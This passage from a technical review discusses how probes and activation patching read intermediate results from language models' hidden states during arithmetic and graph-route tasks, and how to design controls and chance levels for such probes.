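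This result doesn't prove that the state has no bearing on the final answer, because the model could still attend to everything it had written before the swap and use it to correct the swap's effect. The effect on the next name isn't surprising, since the state before a word has to contain what the upper layers need to produce that word.

In the preprint's programs, the next token is the answer, so CSD doesn't have to distinguish between them. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, the two can differ. If the stripped prompt ended just before a name, CSD would probably return the name the model was about to write, right or wrong. If it ended in "The final answer is", the remaining layers would have to get the answer from a state the model had computed to predict a different word, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

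### Answers worked out before the writing starts

Some intermediate results can be decoded before the model has written any steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models short chains of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out the steps, then the answer. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing.

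In problems of this form, the probes read B from Qwen2.5-7B with 99.7 percent accuracy before the written steps began, but A with only 54.7 percent. During writing, accuracy was 100 percent for both. When A depended on two further variables in a row, accuracy for A before writing was 25.1 percent. The model thus seems to solve whatever takes one calculation while it reads the problem, and the rest while it writes the steps. In eight of the nine models compared, accuracy for B before writing was above 90 percent, and in the ninth, Llama 3.2 3B, it was 86.5 percent.

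All values are single digits, so the visible numbers narrow down the possibilities. For example, 8 + B can only be 8 or 9. An accuracy of 54.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model had already worked out A in half of the problems.

The models also solved equations that they didn't need. In one type of problem, a third variable C didn't affect the answer, but the probes could read its value with 99.1 percent accuracy before writing began.

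To find out whether the model uses B, Kudo and colleagues replaced the states at B's equation, from layer 12 up, with those from a problem in which B had a different value. In all 2,000 test problems, the final answer changed to match the new value. Replacing the states at the last three positions of the problem had no effect. The value of B evidently stays at its own equation, where CSD cannot access it, until the model uses it.

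They then repeated the first replacement but forced the model to keep the original written steps. For example, if the prompt contains "B = 2 + 4" and the inserted states encode 5, a model free to write its own steps writes "B = 5" and answers 6. If it has to keep the original steps, "B = 6, A = 1 + 6", it answers 7. The model followed the original text in every case, so the early result affects the answer only through what the model writes.

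The same approach would help with the patches on GSM8K. An investigator could start an unpatched run with the first few words that a patched run produces. If the model still reached the right answer, the state would have contributed nothing beyond those words.

### Controls for futures that never appear in the output

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, asks what evidence would show that a model represents a possible future before it answers, especially the one that would follow from an option it rejects. Sion distinguishes three claims: that the states contain information about such a future, that the model actively constructs it, and that it influences the choice. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

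Even the claim about content requires a precisely defined target, a measurement at a stated position before the output, a signal that changes when the alternative changes, controls against inferring the target from other clues, and a check that the probe can find things known to be there. Sion arrived at several of these requirements through failed experiments. Those experiments examined states just before a one-letter answer, not written reasoning, but the same errors could occur there too.

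Gemma-4-31B-it chose between two routes through a small graph, and the experiments tested whether a probe could identify the second state on the route the model rejected. On 293 pairs of graphs, the probe was right on both members of a pair 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice. But the probe could not identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure revealed little about the model.

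A better probe scored 68.8 percent, but it could have done so without any information about the rejected route. There were only two states at that depth, one on each route, and a control that identified the state on the chosen route and named the other one scored 81.8 percent.

The final design removes this shortcut. The two graphs in a pair lead to the same choice and offer the same candidates, with identical hidden states at the candidates' labels. Only the continuation of the rejected route changes. A decoder that relies on the parts that stay the same has to give the same answer for both graphs, so it can be right on at most one of them:

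$$\text{accuracy}\le\tfrac12.$$

Here the probe scored 52.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from guessing at this sample size. It had already passed its sensitivity checks, scoring 88.6 percent for a label on the chosen route and 75.6 percent for that route's continuation. The result is therefore evidence against a signal that this probe could read, but not against every possible signal. The score rose to 70.3 percent when the rules that differed came before the candidates' labels in the prompt, so that the states at the labels could differ too.

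Paired tests also need a correct chance level. Sion first counted a pair as a success only if both answers were right, and took 25 percent as the chance level. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers for the two graphs gets both right half the time by chance. In simulations with such a decoder, the original rule produced a false positive every time. The revised test scores each graph separately against a chance level of 50 percent.

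To address the problem that Han and colleagues identified, an investigator could look for matched pairs of puzzles in which the model is about to name the same candidate but will end with different answers. A probe that detects only the next name would predict the same answer for both puzzles, so it would be right on at most one.

For CSD, a pair could be `classify(55)`, which returns 7, and `classify(25)`, which takes the other branch of the same function and returns 3. A readout that captures the branch values but not the outcome of the condition couldn't reliably get both right. The sensitivity check would start with a program that states `result = 7`. If CSD can't recover the 7 from a given layer on that program, its failure at that layer on harder programs is no evidence that the model has yet to compute the answer.
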